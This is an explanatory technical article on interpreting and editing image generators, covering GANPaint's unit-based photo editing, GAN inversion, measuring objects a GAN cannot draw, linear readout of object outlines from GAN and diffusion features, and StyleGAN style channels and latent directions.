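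## Editing real photographs with object units: GANPaint

Setting 20 units to fixed values can add a door to a generated church, so the same operation can serve as a painting tool. Bau and colleagues released such a tool, GAN Paint, with their first dissection paper, and describe it on their project page as one of the first image editors to use a GAN. It worked only on the generator's own images. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) extended it to users' own photographs in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, which was much harder.

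### A brush that changes units

The user picks a concept such as "tree", "door" or "dome", chooses to draw or erase, sets the brush's size and strength, and paints over part of the picture. The program finds the squares of layer4's 8×8 grid that the stroke covers. For their version of the tool, Bau and colleagues chose 20 units per concept by IoU. When the user draws, the program sets each of these units at the covered squares to its average activation for the object, multiplied by the brush strength. When the user erases, it sets them to zero.

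The grid is coarse, so a stroke sets only the rough position of a dome, and the later layers determine its outline. In one example, a user replaced a steeple with a dome by painting over it. Some strokes have no effect, for the same unexplained reason that doors don't appear in the sky. Antonio Torralba, who led the project, called GANPaint "a drawing tool with a strong personality" in MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense*.

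The same operation can change how an object looks if each chosen unit is set to its mean positive activation in one reference picture, instead of an average over all pictures. This varied the appearance of trees, but it changed only the shape of domes, not their colour. The tree units therefore carry some information about a tree's style as well as its presence, while a dome's colour apparently depends on other units or on something that taking the mean removes.

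Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* applies the same idea to diffusion models. It describes a 2025 tool in which users paint concepts onto a 16×16 grid. Painting sets a concept's strength, dragging moves the concept, and erasing sets its strength to zero. Each concept is a blend of many learned features. Painting with the full blend for "cat head" produced a cat's head, but painting with only its strongest feature produced an odd creature.

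### Finding a featuremap for a photograph

The generator didn't make the photograph, so there is no featuremap to edit. The program first has to find a featuremap from which the later layers would produce the photograph. This is called inversion, and the survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) describes it as the bridge between real and generated images. Usually no exact solution exists. A 256×256 colour picture consists of 196,608 numbers, while a latent vector has 512, so the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, and few photographs are among them.

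For GANPaint, Bau and colleagues looked for the closest match in two steps. They trained an encoder, a network that takes a picture and estimates the representation behind it. They then improved the estimate by gradient descent on the difference between the photograph $x$ and the generated picture $G(z)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|x - G(z)\|_1 + \lambda \sum_i \frac{1}{M_i}\|F^{(i)}(x) - F^{(i)}(G(z))\|_1$$

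The first term compares colours pixel by pixel. The second compares the activations $F^{(i)}$ that the two pictures cause in layer $i$ of an image classifier, where $M_i$ is the number of features in that layer and $\lambda$ is 10. The program searches for $z$, the layer4 featuremap. The descent adjusts the activations of the three layers before layer4 instead of changing $z$ directly, which keeps the result close to featuremaps that the generator would produce.

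On pictures the generator had made itself, this recovered the true values with a correlation of about 99.9%. On photographs, it got the broad shapes and colours right but lost the details. In *State of the Art on Neural Rendering*, Tewari, Fried and colleagues (2020) describe two resulting problems. The generator redraws the entire photograph inaccurately, even where the user changed nothing, and the new object may not match the photograph around it. An earlier editor, iGAN, avoided the first problem by using an image filter to transfer the edit from the generated picture back to the photograph. According to Tewari and colleagues, editors of this kind worked on low-resolution pictures of a single object.

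### Fitting the late layers to one picture

GANPaint changes the generator slightly for each photograph. Bau and colleagues rely on the division of labour that dissection had found, with objects and layout in the early layers and edges and colours in the late ones. After the inversion, the procedure is as follows:

1. Apply the user's stroke to the layer4 featuremap, which gives $z_e$.
2. Run the early layers unchanged, so that the object units keep their meaning.
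3. In the late layers, which span four grid sizes, multiply every activation by $1+\delta$. A $\delta$ of 0.1 makes an activation 10% stronger.
4. Train a small network, which takes no input, to output all the $\delta$ values. Stop when the picture matches the photograph everywhere outside the stroke.

Writing $G'$ for the adjusted generator, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|(G'(z_e) - x)\odot(1-\text{mask})\|_1 + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2$$

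where the mask is 1 under the stroke and 0 outside it, and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ is 0.1. The first term ignores the pixels under the stroke, since the photograph doesn't show what should be there. The second keeps the adjustments small.

The training takes 1,000 steps and less than 30 seconds on one graphics processor. On unedited pictures, it reached an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30.6 decibels. For colour values from 0 to 255, PSNR is

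$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square error}}$$

so 30.6 corresponds to a typical error of about 7.5 levels. After only 100 steps the PSNR was 24.6, or an error of about 15 levels. Users don't have to wait for each result, because the interface shows a rougher preview from a second generator, whose weights the program fits once to the uploaded photograph.

A good match outside the stroke is weak evidence of what the generator represents, because the $\delta$ values can reproduce details that the generator could not produce. Cars and lampposts in photographs of churches were missing from the inverted picture and reappeared after the fitting. They reappeared as corrections to late featuremaps, so the user still had no units for moving or removing a car.

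The units also limit what the object edits can do. When a user erased the chairs from a room, distorted pieces such as chair legs remained. Chairs were hard to remove from generated conference rooms too.

### Human judgements of the edited photographs

Bau and colleagues compared the fitting step with four standard ways of pasting part of one picture into another, and with two simpler versions of their own method. They asked 206 online workers which of two insertions looked more realistic, and collected 1,200 comparisons per method on 20 edited pictures.

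| Alternative to the full method | Judgements that preferred the alternative |
|---|---|
| Colour transfer | 16.8% |
| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Generator without any fitting | 37.4% |
| Generator with weights fitted to the unedited photograph | 33.1% |

The full method's lead over Laplacian blending, which predates deep learning, is small. Even if the 1,200 judgements had been independent, 47.2% would be just under two standard errors from an even split, and they were not independent because they covered only 20 pictures. The full method was visibly better in some cases, such as adding a new dome to an old building, where it kept the edges sharp while the blending methods smoothed them.

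All four blending methods pasted in an object that the generator had drawn with its edited units. The comparison therefore measures how well the new object merges with the photograph, not whether editing units is a better way to make the object. The workers also saw the unfitted generator's picture as the example of what to insert, which Bau and colleagues think may have raised that version's score.

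### Whether to change activations or weights

The last row of the table is the evidence for adjusting activations rather than weights. Bau and colleagues report that fitting the weights directly makes the generator too sensitive to small changes in its input, so edits cause artifacts. But the program also fitted the weights to the whole photograph before the edit, whereas it fitted the $\delta$ values after the edit and only outside the stroke. Fitting the weights under the same conditions as the $\delta$ values would show whether the artifacts came from adjusting weights or from when and where they were fitted.

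In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) dispute the conclusion. They edited photographs of faces with StyleGAN2. Their method first finds the single vector $w$ whose picture is closest to the photograph, then holds $w$ fixed and trains the generator's weights for 350 steps until the generator produces the photograph from $w$. An extra term can penalise changes to the pictures generated from nearby vectors. The whole process takes less than three minutes.

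Inverting to a single $w$ gives a poor likeness that is easy to edit. A common alternative finds a separate vector for each layer, which improves the likeness but makes edits weaker. Roich and colleagues measured both on 1,000 photographs of celebrities:

| Method | Similarity of identity to the photograph | Head rotation from the same edit |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, original weights | 0.80 | 15.0° |
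| One vector per layer, original weights | 0.85 | 11.2° |
| One vector, fitted weights | 0.90 | 14.9° |

Fitting the weights therefore improved the likeness and barely reduced editability. This is good evidence that fitted weights need not spoil later edits, at least for faces. It doesn't show that fitted weights would have worked in GANPaint, which changed 20 units in a Progressive GAN that generates whole scenes, whereas Roich and colleagues moved $w$ along directions that change pose, age or expression.

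Some parts of a photograph are harder to invert than others. *Spatially-Adaptive Multilayer Selection for GAN Inversion and Editing* (Parmar, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that a StyleGAN2 trained on cars could reproduce the car and the sky but not the shrubs and fences, which are rarer in the training photographs. Its method can invert each region at any of five places in the generator, from the style vectors to the features of the tenth layer. A trained network predicts the region's error at each place, and the method picks the earliest place with an acceptable error. A region inverted at the tenth layer looks right, but an edit affects it only through the layers after that. Faithful copies of shrubs and fences are therefore harder to edit, as are the cars in GANPaint's church photographs.

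### Counting the missing objects

An editor cannot activate units for an object that the generator never learned to draw. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for such objects by running the segmentation network on 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated pictures, then comparing the area that each of 336 object classes covered in the two sets. The church generator produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences. Generated kitchens lacked chairs and exhaust hoods, and generated living rooms lacked coffee tables and ottomans.

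The Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD) summarises the differences in a single number. It uses the same formula as FID but replaces a classifier's activations with the number of pixels in each object class.

| Compared with bedroom photographs | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, a GAN from 2017 | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of bedroom photographs | 5.57 |

The last row shows the distance expected by chance alone at this sample size. StyleGAN's distance from the photographs is about four times that. It matched the area of beds, curtains and cushions, which WGAN-GP drew too rarely, but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. Large objects dominate the score because the formula squares the differences in average area. If the missing bed area is ten times the missing lamp area, it adds a hundred times as much to the score.

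These counts can't distinguish an absent object from one too distorted for the segmentation network to recognise. To tell the two apart, Bau and colleagues examined how the generator reconstructs photographs that contain the missing objects.

### Proving that a generator cannot draw something

If the reconstruction of a photograph lacks a fence, the generator may be unable to draw one, or the search may have failed to find the right latent vector. The second explanation was a serious one, since earlier inversion methods could not even recover pictures that a Progressive GAN had made itself. Bau and colleagues therefore inverted only the later layers, $G_f$, and searched for a featuremap $r$ instead of a latent vector. This is enough for their purpose because every picture from the full generator also passes through those layers:

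$$\text{range}(G) \subset \text{range}(G_f)$$

If no featuremap makes the later layers render a fence, then no latent vector can make the full generator render one. The converse does not hold, because a fence in the reconstruction would show only that some featuremap produces it, and the early layers might never output that featuremap.

The search for $r$ starts from an encoder that Bau and colleagues trained one layer at a time, with a small network to undo each layer of the generator. The search then makes small changes to the early layers' outputs until the picture is as close to the photograph as possible. GANPaint, by contrast, changes the late layers, which is why it can restore a car that the original generator cannot draw. On 100 generated pictures, the new search recovered the featuremaps and pixels with over 99% accuracy.

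The logic is sound, but one premise depends on how well the search works. A penalty keeps $r$ close to the encoder's first guess, so the search doesn't cover every possible featuremap. Its success on generated pictures shows that it works when a solution exists and the first guess is good, but the first guess may be much worse for a photograph. The result is therefore strong evidence of an omission, but not proof.

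Bau and colleagues found that the reconstructions left some objects out rather than blurring or distorting them. Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared as if the scene had never contained them. Other objects turned into something the generator could draw. When a bedroom generator reconstructed a dining room, a table with a white cloth came to resemble a bed with a white sheet.

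Training may favour leaving a difficult object out over drawing it badly. A malformed person makes it easier for the discriminator to identify a picture as generated, while a church with nobody in front of it looks like an ordinary photograph, and the missing people are noticeable only across many pictures. Rarity alone doesn't explain which objects go missing, since Bau and colleagues note that people are more common than fountains in the church photographs. People may be harder to draw because their poses and clothes vary so much, but nobody tested this.

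The inclusion above also limits unit editing. With the cut at layer4, every edit in GANPaint is a choice of $r$. If no featuremap at that layer produces a large human figure, no set of units in the layer, including these 20, can add one to a church. Other generators can have the missing object. For example, the conference-room generator has units for people's heads and bodies.

### Omissions in diffusion models

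A fixed list of 336 classes can reveal only the omission of things that someone thought to list. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead used 32,000 visual concepts that a sparse autoencoder learned automatically from the activations of an image-recognition model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. They took 10,000 photographs with captions, had four diffusion models generate a picture from each caption, and compared how strongly each concept appeared in the photographs and in the generated pictures.

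All four models produced some concepts far too rarely, including bird feeders, DVD discs and the plain white background of documents. They produced others too often, such as palm trees and wood textures, but underproduction was more pronounced. Two versions of Stable Diffusion had much the same gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 across concepts. The correlations between the older version and the two models from other families were only 0.41 and 0.46, so the training photographs can't be the whole cause. Rare concepts had the largest errors.

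Because these models work from captions, a model that can draw a bird feeder may still leave it out if it doesn't connect the caption's words with the object. Bohacek and colleagues compared only the finished pictures, so they can't distinguish this failure from an inability to draw the object. One way to try would be to invert a diffusion model's later layers on a photograph of a bird feeder.

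## Reading object outlines from a generator's features

A single unit outlines objects only roughly. For example, the table unit in Bau and colleagues' dining-room generator has an IoU of 0.34. But all the units in a layer together determine where every table goes. In 2020 and 2021, several groups tried to read object outlines from many units at once, usually across several layers.

A combination of units can outline an object that no single unit outlines well. Suppose one unit has the value 2 on the table and the floor and 0 on the wall, while another has the value 2 on the floor only. If the table and the floor cover equal areas, the first unit's IoU with the table is 0.5 and the second's is 0. Subtracting the second unit from the first leaves 2 on the table and 0 everywhere else, which gives an IoU of 1.

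### A weighted sum at each pixel

The method enlarges every feature map to the size of the finished picture and stacks them, so that each pixel has a list of numbers called its feature vector. In the Progressive GAN that Bau and colleagues dissected, the 14 internal layers would give 4,032 numbers per pixel. A small classifier predicts each pixel's class, such as "hair" or "bed", from its vector.

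Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, used the simplest kind of classifier. It computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the highest sum:

$$s_p = \sum_i T_i \, x^{\uparrow}_{i,p}$$

Here $x^{\uparrow}_{i,p}$ holds the enlarged activations of layer $i$ at pixel $p$, and $T_i$ is a table of weights with one row per class. For each generator, they produced 51,200 pictures, labelled them with a segmentation network, and adjusted the weights until the sums reproduced those labels. They then tested the result on 10,000 further pictures. If a nonlinear classifier did much better, the outlines would be present in a more tangled form, so they also trained two of those. The table gives the mean IoU over all classes, in percent, for the linear classifier and for the better of the two nonlinear ones:

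| Linear / nonlinear | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 65.5 / 66.5 | 33.2 / 34.3 | 51.3 / 53.0 |
| StyleGAN | 69.1 / 70.5 | 39.9 / 43.3 | 35.4 / 37.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | 79.7 / 81.0 | 53.9 / 55.8 | 37.7 / 38.7 |

In seven of the nine cases, the linear classifier came within 3.5% of the nonlinear one, and in the other two within 8%. Xu and Zheng conclude that GANs encode outlines linearly. The comparison is a little weaker than it looks because their second nonlinear classifier did worse than the linear one on every bedroom and church generator, probably because of how it was trained. A better nonlinear classifier might widen the gap. The scores also measure agreement with a segmentation network, so some of the errors may be mistakes by that network.

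These averages over many classes aren't comparable with the 0.34 of a single table unit. But the linear classifier's outlines follow object edges at the picture's full resolution, which a unit with an 8×8 grid cannot do.

Each class's row of weights is a direction in the space of feature vectors, so the vectors of pixels in one class should point in roughly the same direction. To check this, Xu and Zheng took 3,000 generated faces, scaled every pixel's vector to length 1 and averaged the vectors of each class. They then assigned each pixel to the class with the nearest average, which segmented the faces reasonably well without training any weights. The mistakes were mostly at the boundaries between classes.

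### Sixteen labelled pictures

A linear classifier is simple, so it should need few labelled examples. With 16 labelled pictures from StyleGAN2, it reached 88% of its full score on faces, 78% on bedrooms and 74% on churches. With one picture, it reached 70% on faces but only 40% on bedrooms, where the furniture varies more.

Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021), in *DatasetGAN*, turned this economy into a way of producing training data. One annotator outlined the parts of 16 to 40 StyleGAN pictures per subject, in as many as 34 parts for a face, which took about five hours per subject. Each pixel's vector had 5,056 numbers, and ten small three-layer networks voted on its class. Zhang and colleagues then generated 10,000 pictures with automatic labels, discarded the tenth on which the ten networks were least certain, and trained an ordinary segmentation network on the rest. They tested that network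 on real photographs, against two other ways of using the same hand-labelled pictures:

| Mean IoU on photographs (%) | Labelled pictures | DatasetGAN | Hand labels plus unlabelled photographs | Fine-tuning a network trained on other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 12 parts | 16 | 45.6 | 28.7 | 24.9 |
| Faces, 34 parts | 16 | 53.5 | 48.2 | 45.8 |
| Birds, 11 parts | 30 | 36.8 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
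| Bedrooms, 19 classes | 40 | 36.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 |

On the 12 car parts, 25 labelled pictures gave about the same result as training directly on 2,600 labelled photographs. However, the classifier can only outline what the generator draws. StyleGAN's birds had blurred or missing legs, so the synthetic labels almost never included legs, and the final network did poorly on legs. The annotator also found fewer objects in generated bedrooms than in photographed ones (37.8 against 47.8 on average), though the photographs had a higher resolution.

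*Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation* (Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn, 2021) used StyleGAN2's features to segment images with as few as one labelled picture. Each test photograph was inverted to obtain its feature maps. On ten classes of face region, one labelled picture worked about as well as 150 did for a conventional segmentation network, and ten worked about as well as 500. The score weights each class by its area, so it can be high despite failures on small or rare regions. With ten labelled pictures it was 85.2%, although ears scored 27.0% and clothes 23.6%.

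They also compared classifiers trained on one labelled face. A linear classifier scored 74.0%, a network with two hidden layers 74.1%, and a large convolutional network, which also uses the surrounding pixels, 77.9%. The first two scores are nearly equal, which fits Xu and Zheng's conclusion, but a single example may be too little to train a more complex classifier.

The choice of layers mattered more. Features from the 16×16 and 32×32 grids alone scored 79.1%, slightly more than features from all the layers together. The coarser grids scored 59.6% and the finer ones 69.0%. Dissection had also found most of its object units in the middle of the generator.

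Tritrong and colleagues repeated the ten-label test with networks trained on face photographs for other tasks. A network that traces edges scored 70.3%, one that colours grey pictures 66.1%, and one that puts shuffled pieces of a picture back in order 60.4%, all well below the GAN's 85.2%. Face outlines are therefore easier to read from some networks trained on faces than from others.

### Object parts without labels

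In all these experiments, people or a segmentation network supplied the classes. Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) worked without predefined classes in *Editing in Style*. They treated the activations at each location of a StyleGAN layer's 32×32 grid as one vector and grouped these vectors by direction with k-means clustering. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

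In a face generator, the groups covered the eyes, nose and mouth, and in a bedroom generator they covered beds, pillows and windows. The vector at a pillow is therefore more like the vector at a pillow in another picture than like the vector at the bed beneath it. The grouping used no labels, so it gives better evidence than a trained classifier would that the division into parts comes from the generator. Collins and colleagues still had some influence, since they chose the layer and the number of groups by looking at the results.

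### The same readout in diffusion models

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's network takes a noisy picture as input, so an experimenter can get features for a real photograph by adding noise to it and running the network once, without inversion. Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, did this at three noise levels and stacked the activations of five blocks, which gave 8,448 numbers per pixel. They trained the same ensemble of small classifiers as Zhang and colleagues, on 20 to 40 labelled photographs per subject.

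| Mean IoU on photographs (%) | Bedrooms | Cats | Horses | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion features | 49.4 | 53.7 | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| Features of a network that fills in missing patches | 45.0 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 58.8 |
| DatasetGAN | 31.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| StyleGAN2 features after inversion | 13.9 | 21.4 | 17.7 | 51.7 |

The last row is low partly because inversion reproduces scenes badly, so the features belong to a different picture from the one being tested. DatasetGAN was also at a disadvantage because its labelled pictures were generated. When Baranchuk and colleagues trained their classifiers on the same labelled GAN bedrooms, the classifiers still scored 43.3%, so the pictures explain only part of the gap. The more important comparison is with the second row, where a network that learned only to fill in hidden parts of photographs came close to the diffusion model on every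 subject. Outlines can therefore also be read from the features of a network that wasn't trained to generate whole pictures.

The middle blocks were the most informative, as in GANs, and the features were most useful when the picture contained little noise. Large objects could be read from the features earlier in denoising than small ones. In later work on a transformer-based diffusion model, information was also spread over several blocks. In *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026), reading several blocks at once raised a linear classifier's score on a set of varied scenes by 1.8 points for one design and 2.9 for another.

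Recent methods read outlines from diffusion models that take written prompts, without using labelled masks. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) started from a method that compares the features at each location with a vector for each class name. This starting method had a mean IoU of 52.7% on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects. Spreading the scores between locations with similar features raised this to 56.4%. Averaging over three denoising steps and adding typical appearances of each class, collected from unlabelled photographs, raised it to 57.4%. On ADE20K, which has many more classes, *MAVISEG* achieved its best result, 37.3%, with attention maps from an earlier method, *Seg4Diff* (2025).

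Chakraborty and colleagues argue that much of the information is in the model but gets lost in the readout. Their gains partly support this, because the score rose while the model stayed the same. The researchers don't show how much of the remaining error also comes from the readout. For comparison, a linear classifier on the features of *DINOv3* (2025), which does not generate images, scored 86.6% on PASCAL VOC and 55.9% on ADE20K, but it was trained on labelled masks.

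*Diffuse2Seg* (Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) also works without class names. It uses the attention weights of Stable Diffusion 2, which set how much each image patch draws on every other patch, to spread labels outwards from a grid of points until they reach an object's edge. A small segmentation model trained on the resulting masks and then on 100 labelled images reached 93.5% of the score of a reference model trained on 100,000.

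Image generators can now also produce outlines directly, without anyone reading their features. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes a model that takes a photograph and an instruction such as "cat: red" and outputs the mask as a picture. It beat specialised segmentation models on benchmarks whose training data it had not used. This shows that an image generator can learn to use outlines, but it does not show which features carry them.

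### What a successful readout proves

A successful readout shows that a simple calculation can extract the outlines, which the feature maps had to contain in some form. It is less clear whether this is evidence about the generator's own categories, and an experiment in Tritrong and colleagues' supplement gives good reason for doubt. They drew arbitrary shapes that followed no feature or edge on a face, and trained the classifier on those. The classifier found the same regions on other faces, even when the head was turned.

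The generator is unlikely to have a dedicated representation for a scribble across the cheek. Its features more likely encode the position of each point on the face so finely that a classifier can pick out almost any region. A classifier that finds mouths might be using the same position information, in which case the category "mouth" comes from the annotator. Collins and colleagues' clusters are less open to this objection because the algorithm found them without labeled boundaries.

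With thousands of numbers per pixel, a classifier might also find a useful pattern by luck. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested for this in Stable Diffusion. They trained linear classifiers to separate the main object from the background, using labels from a separate detector run on the finished pictures. They compared the classifiers' output with these labels using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. It averaged 0.85 at the last denoising step. The best score with a randomly initialised copy of the network was 0.30, so most of the information the classifiers read from the features came from training.

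Chen and colleagues also read the features while the model was generating a picture. This removes an ambiguity in Baranchuk and colleagues' experiment, where the network received a nearly clean photograph and could have been analysing what was already in it. After 5 of the 15 denoising steps, the average Dice score was already 0.84. The object's outline was readable as early as the second step, when the detector could find nothing in the noisy picture.

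None of this shows that the model uses the outline in the form the classifier reads. A linear classifier could outline every tree correctly by relying on a unit that has almost no effect on the next layer, so changing that unit would barely change the picture.

### Changing what the classifier reads

Zhang, Tritrong, Baranchuk and their colleagues only read features, but Xu and Zheng also edited pictures. A user redraws the outlines, for example to remove some hair, and the program adjusts the latent vector until the linear classifier's output matches the new drawing. A classifier trained on eight labelled pictures was enough to guide these edits, and they preserved the rest of the face better than edits guided by a full segmentation network. However, each edit changes every feature in the generator, and the classifier only measures how closely the outlines match the drawing. A program that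 segments the finished pixels can measure this too, so a successful edit does not show that the generator uses the directions that the classifier reads.

Collins and colleagues worked more directly with the features. For each cluster, they calculated which units were most active there, then copied those units' style scales from a reference picture. This gave one face the eyes or mouth of another with little change elsewhere, though a new nose slightly altered the rest of the face. FID rose from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. The units clearly affect the chosen parts, but some of the precision is to be expected, because rescaling a unit changes it most where it is most active, and they had selected the units that were most active on each part.

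A direct test has to change the features along the directions the classifier uses while keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed. Chen and colleagues ran such a test by shifting the object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, then adjusting the activations by gradient descent until the classifier's output matched the shifted mask. They repeated this in the first five denoising steps and let the model finish the picture. The object usually moved at least part of the way. Over 1,851 pictures, the median Dice score between the shifted mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69, against 0.46 for their baseline.

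This is good evidence that the model uses something close to what the classifier reads, but gradient descent can change other properties of the activations at the same time, so the directions may not account for the whole effect. Changing the activations in later steps could not move the object effectively, even though the outline was at least as easy to read there. By then the partly denoised picture probably fixed the object's position, and the readable outline may have been largely a consequence of that.

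## Single style channels compared with latent directions

Moving a generator's input along a *latent direction* slightly changes almost all of the generator's thousands of units. A *style channel* in StyleGAN2 is a single number that scales just one unit across the whole picture. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) traces interest in style channels to GAN dissection, which had linked individual units to kinds of object. If that link holds in StyleGAN2, scaling one unit should change one thing in the picture.

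### From 512 numbers to 9,088

A StyleGAN2 that makes pictures of 1024×1024 pixels has four sets of numbers that an experimenter can change:

| Space | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | the random numbers |
| W | 512 | the vector $w$ that a small network computes from them, the same for all layers |
| W+ | 9,216 | a separate vector of 512 numbers for each of 18 layers |
| S | 9,088 | the styles |

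In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) named the last of these StyleSpace. Of its 9,088 style channels, 6,048 scale the units that pass features up to the next layer. The other 3,040 belong to side branches that turn the features at each resolution into colours.

Each layer $\ell$ computes its styles from $w$ by an affine map, which is a table of weights $A^{(\ell)}$ plus a fixed offset. A step of size $\alpha$ along a direction $n$ therefore changes the styles by the same amount in every picture:

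$$s^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}w + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad A^{(\ell)}(w+\alpha n) + b^{(\ell)} = s^{(\ell)} + \alpha A^{(\ell)} n$$

In an invented generator, $w$ has two numbers and the three styles are $2w_1 + w_2$, $w_1 - w_2$ and $w_1 + 3w_2$. Raising $w_1$ by 1 changes the styles by 2, 1 and 1. Raising both numbers by 1 changes them by 3, 0 and 4, so only the second stays the same. In the real generator, a direction in W has 512 numbers and can leave at most 511 styles with independent weights unchanged, so a step in W will in general change thousands of the 9,088 styles. In W+, a step at one layer changes at most 1,024 styles, because it affects only those computed from that layer's vector.

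The generator computes all 9,088 styles of an ordinary picture from 512 numbers, so most combinations of styles never occur. Changing only one style channel almost always produces a combination that the unaltered generator would not use, so the edit may not be faithful in Besserve and colleagues' sense.

### Finding a direction

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for an attribute such as smiling. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and trained a linear classifier on the latent vectors of most of these. The direction $n$ is perpendicular to this classifier's boundary, a flat surface that separates smiling from unsmiling faces. To edit a face, they replaced $z$ with $z + \alpha n$. For a Progressive GAN, the boundaries sorted held-out extreme faces with over 95% accuracy and the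 remaining faces with over 75%.

A boundary can separate old faces from young ones without giving a clean control for age. When Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 faces along the age direction, the classifier's age score rose by 0.50, but its score for looking male also rose, by 0.35. The eyeglasses direction raised the male score by 0.37 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24. Age, gender and eyeglasses are also correlated in the training photographs. To separate two attributes, they subtracted from one direction the part that it shares with the other:

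$$n_1 - (n_1^{T} n_2)\, n_2$$

This reduced the side effects in their examples. In StyleGAN's W space, the directions were already almost perpendicular, so the subtraction changed little, and making a face look older still added glasses. Perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee that two attributes will change independently in the image.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found latent directions without labels in *GANSpace*. They drew many random vectors, computed $w$ for each, and found the principal components of the $w$ vectors. The first component is the direction along which these vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A person then tries each component and names its effect. In the generators they examined, large changes in viewpoint and geometry were limited to the first 20 components. In a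 cat generator, randomising the first eight changed the pose and camera angle but left the cat's appearance roughly constant. Randomising eight directions picked at random changed almost nothing.

Principal components are uncorrelated, but each can still combine several attributes. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023) also found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan got cleaner edits with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated.

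Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, skipped the sampling as well. Their method, SeFa, looks only at the weights and picks the direction that changes the styles most for a step of length 1:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{\|n\|=1} \|A n\|^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^{T}A$, the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the squared length of the change produced by a step of 1 along its eigenvector. In the invented generator above, the best direction is about (0.48, 0.87), and a step of 1 along it changes the three styles by 1.84, −0.39 and 3.11. The calculation takes less than a second for a real generator. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as roughly GANSpace's analysis applied to weights instead of latent vectors.

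In a comparison on StyleGAN faces, users preferred SeFa's edits to GANSpace's 59% of the time. But SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses in a Progressive GAN. The nearest match was the gender direction, which raised the male score by 0.55 and the eyeglasses score by 0.09. Shen and Zhou explain that SeFa finds large variations, and the presence of glasses is too small a variation. This seriously limits SeFa for work on objects, because many objects take up only a small part of the picture.

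### Layout in early layers, colour in late ones

StyleGAN receives $w$ at every layer, so an experimenter can also move $w$ along a direction at only some layers. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, used this to find which layers control which properties of a room. They trained one StyleGAN on images of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, and found directions from classifier boundaries, as in InterFaceGAN.

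A boundary alone was a poor guide to what the generator can vary. In a test on a bedroom generator, even the worst of their boundaries, for "railroad", reached 72.3% accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore moved $K = 1{,}000$ pictures by a fixed step $\lambda = 2$ along each direction $n_i$ and scored them again with the classifier $F_i$:

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(F_i(G(z^k+\lambda n_i)) - F_i(G(z^k)),\; 0\big)$$

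If the classifier's output changes by +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 for three pictures, the score is (0.3 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.17. Because the formula counts decreases as zero, a direction that only makes the output fluctuate also gets a positive score. The ranking of attributes is therefore more informative than the scores. For the layer analysis, Yang and colleagues applied the step to the styles of particular layers rather than to $z$.

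They also asked 20 people which group of layers was best for each kind of edit:

| Layers (of 14, counting from 0) | What they mainly control | People who chose this group for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | layout | 95% |
| 2–5 | objects | 90% |
| 6–11 | attributes such as lighting | 85% |
| 12–13 | colour scheme | 75% |

In some cases, the choice of layers mattered more than the choice of direction. At layers 0 and 1, the directions for layout, type of room, lighting and colour all changed only the layout. Applying the lighting direction at every layer changed the furniture as well as the lighting, but applying it only at layers 6 to 11 changed just the lighting.

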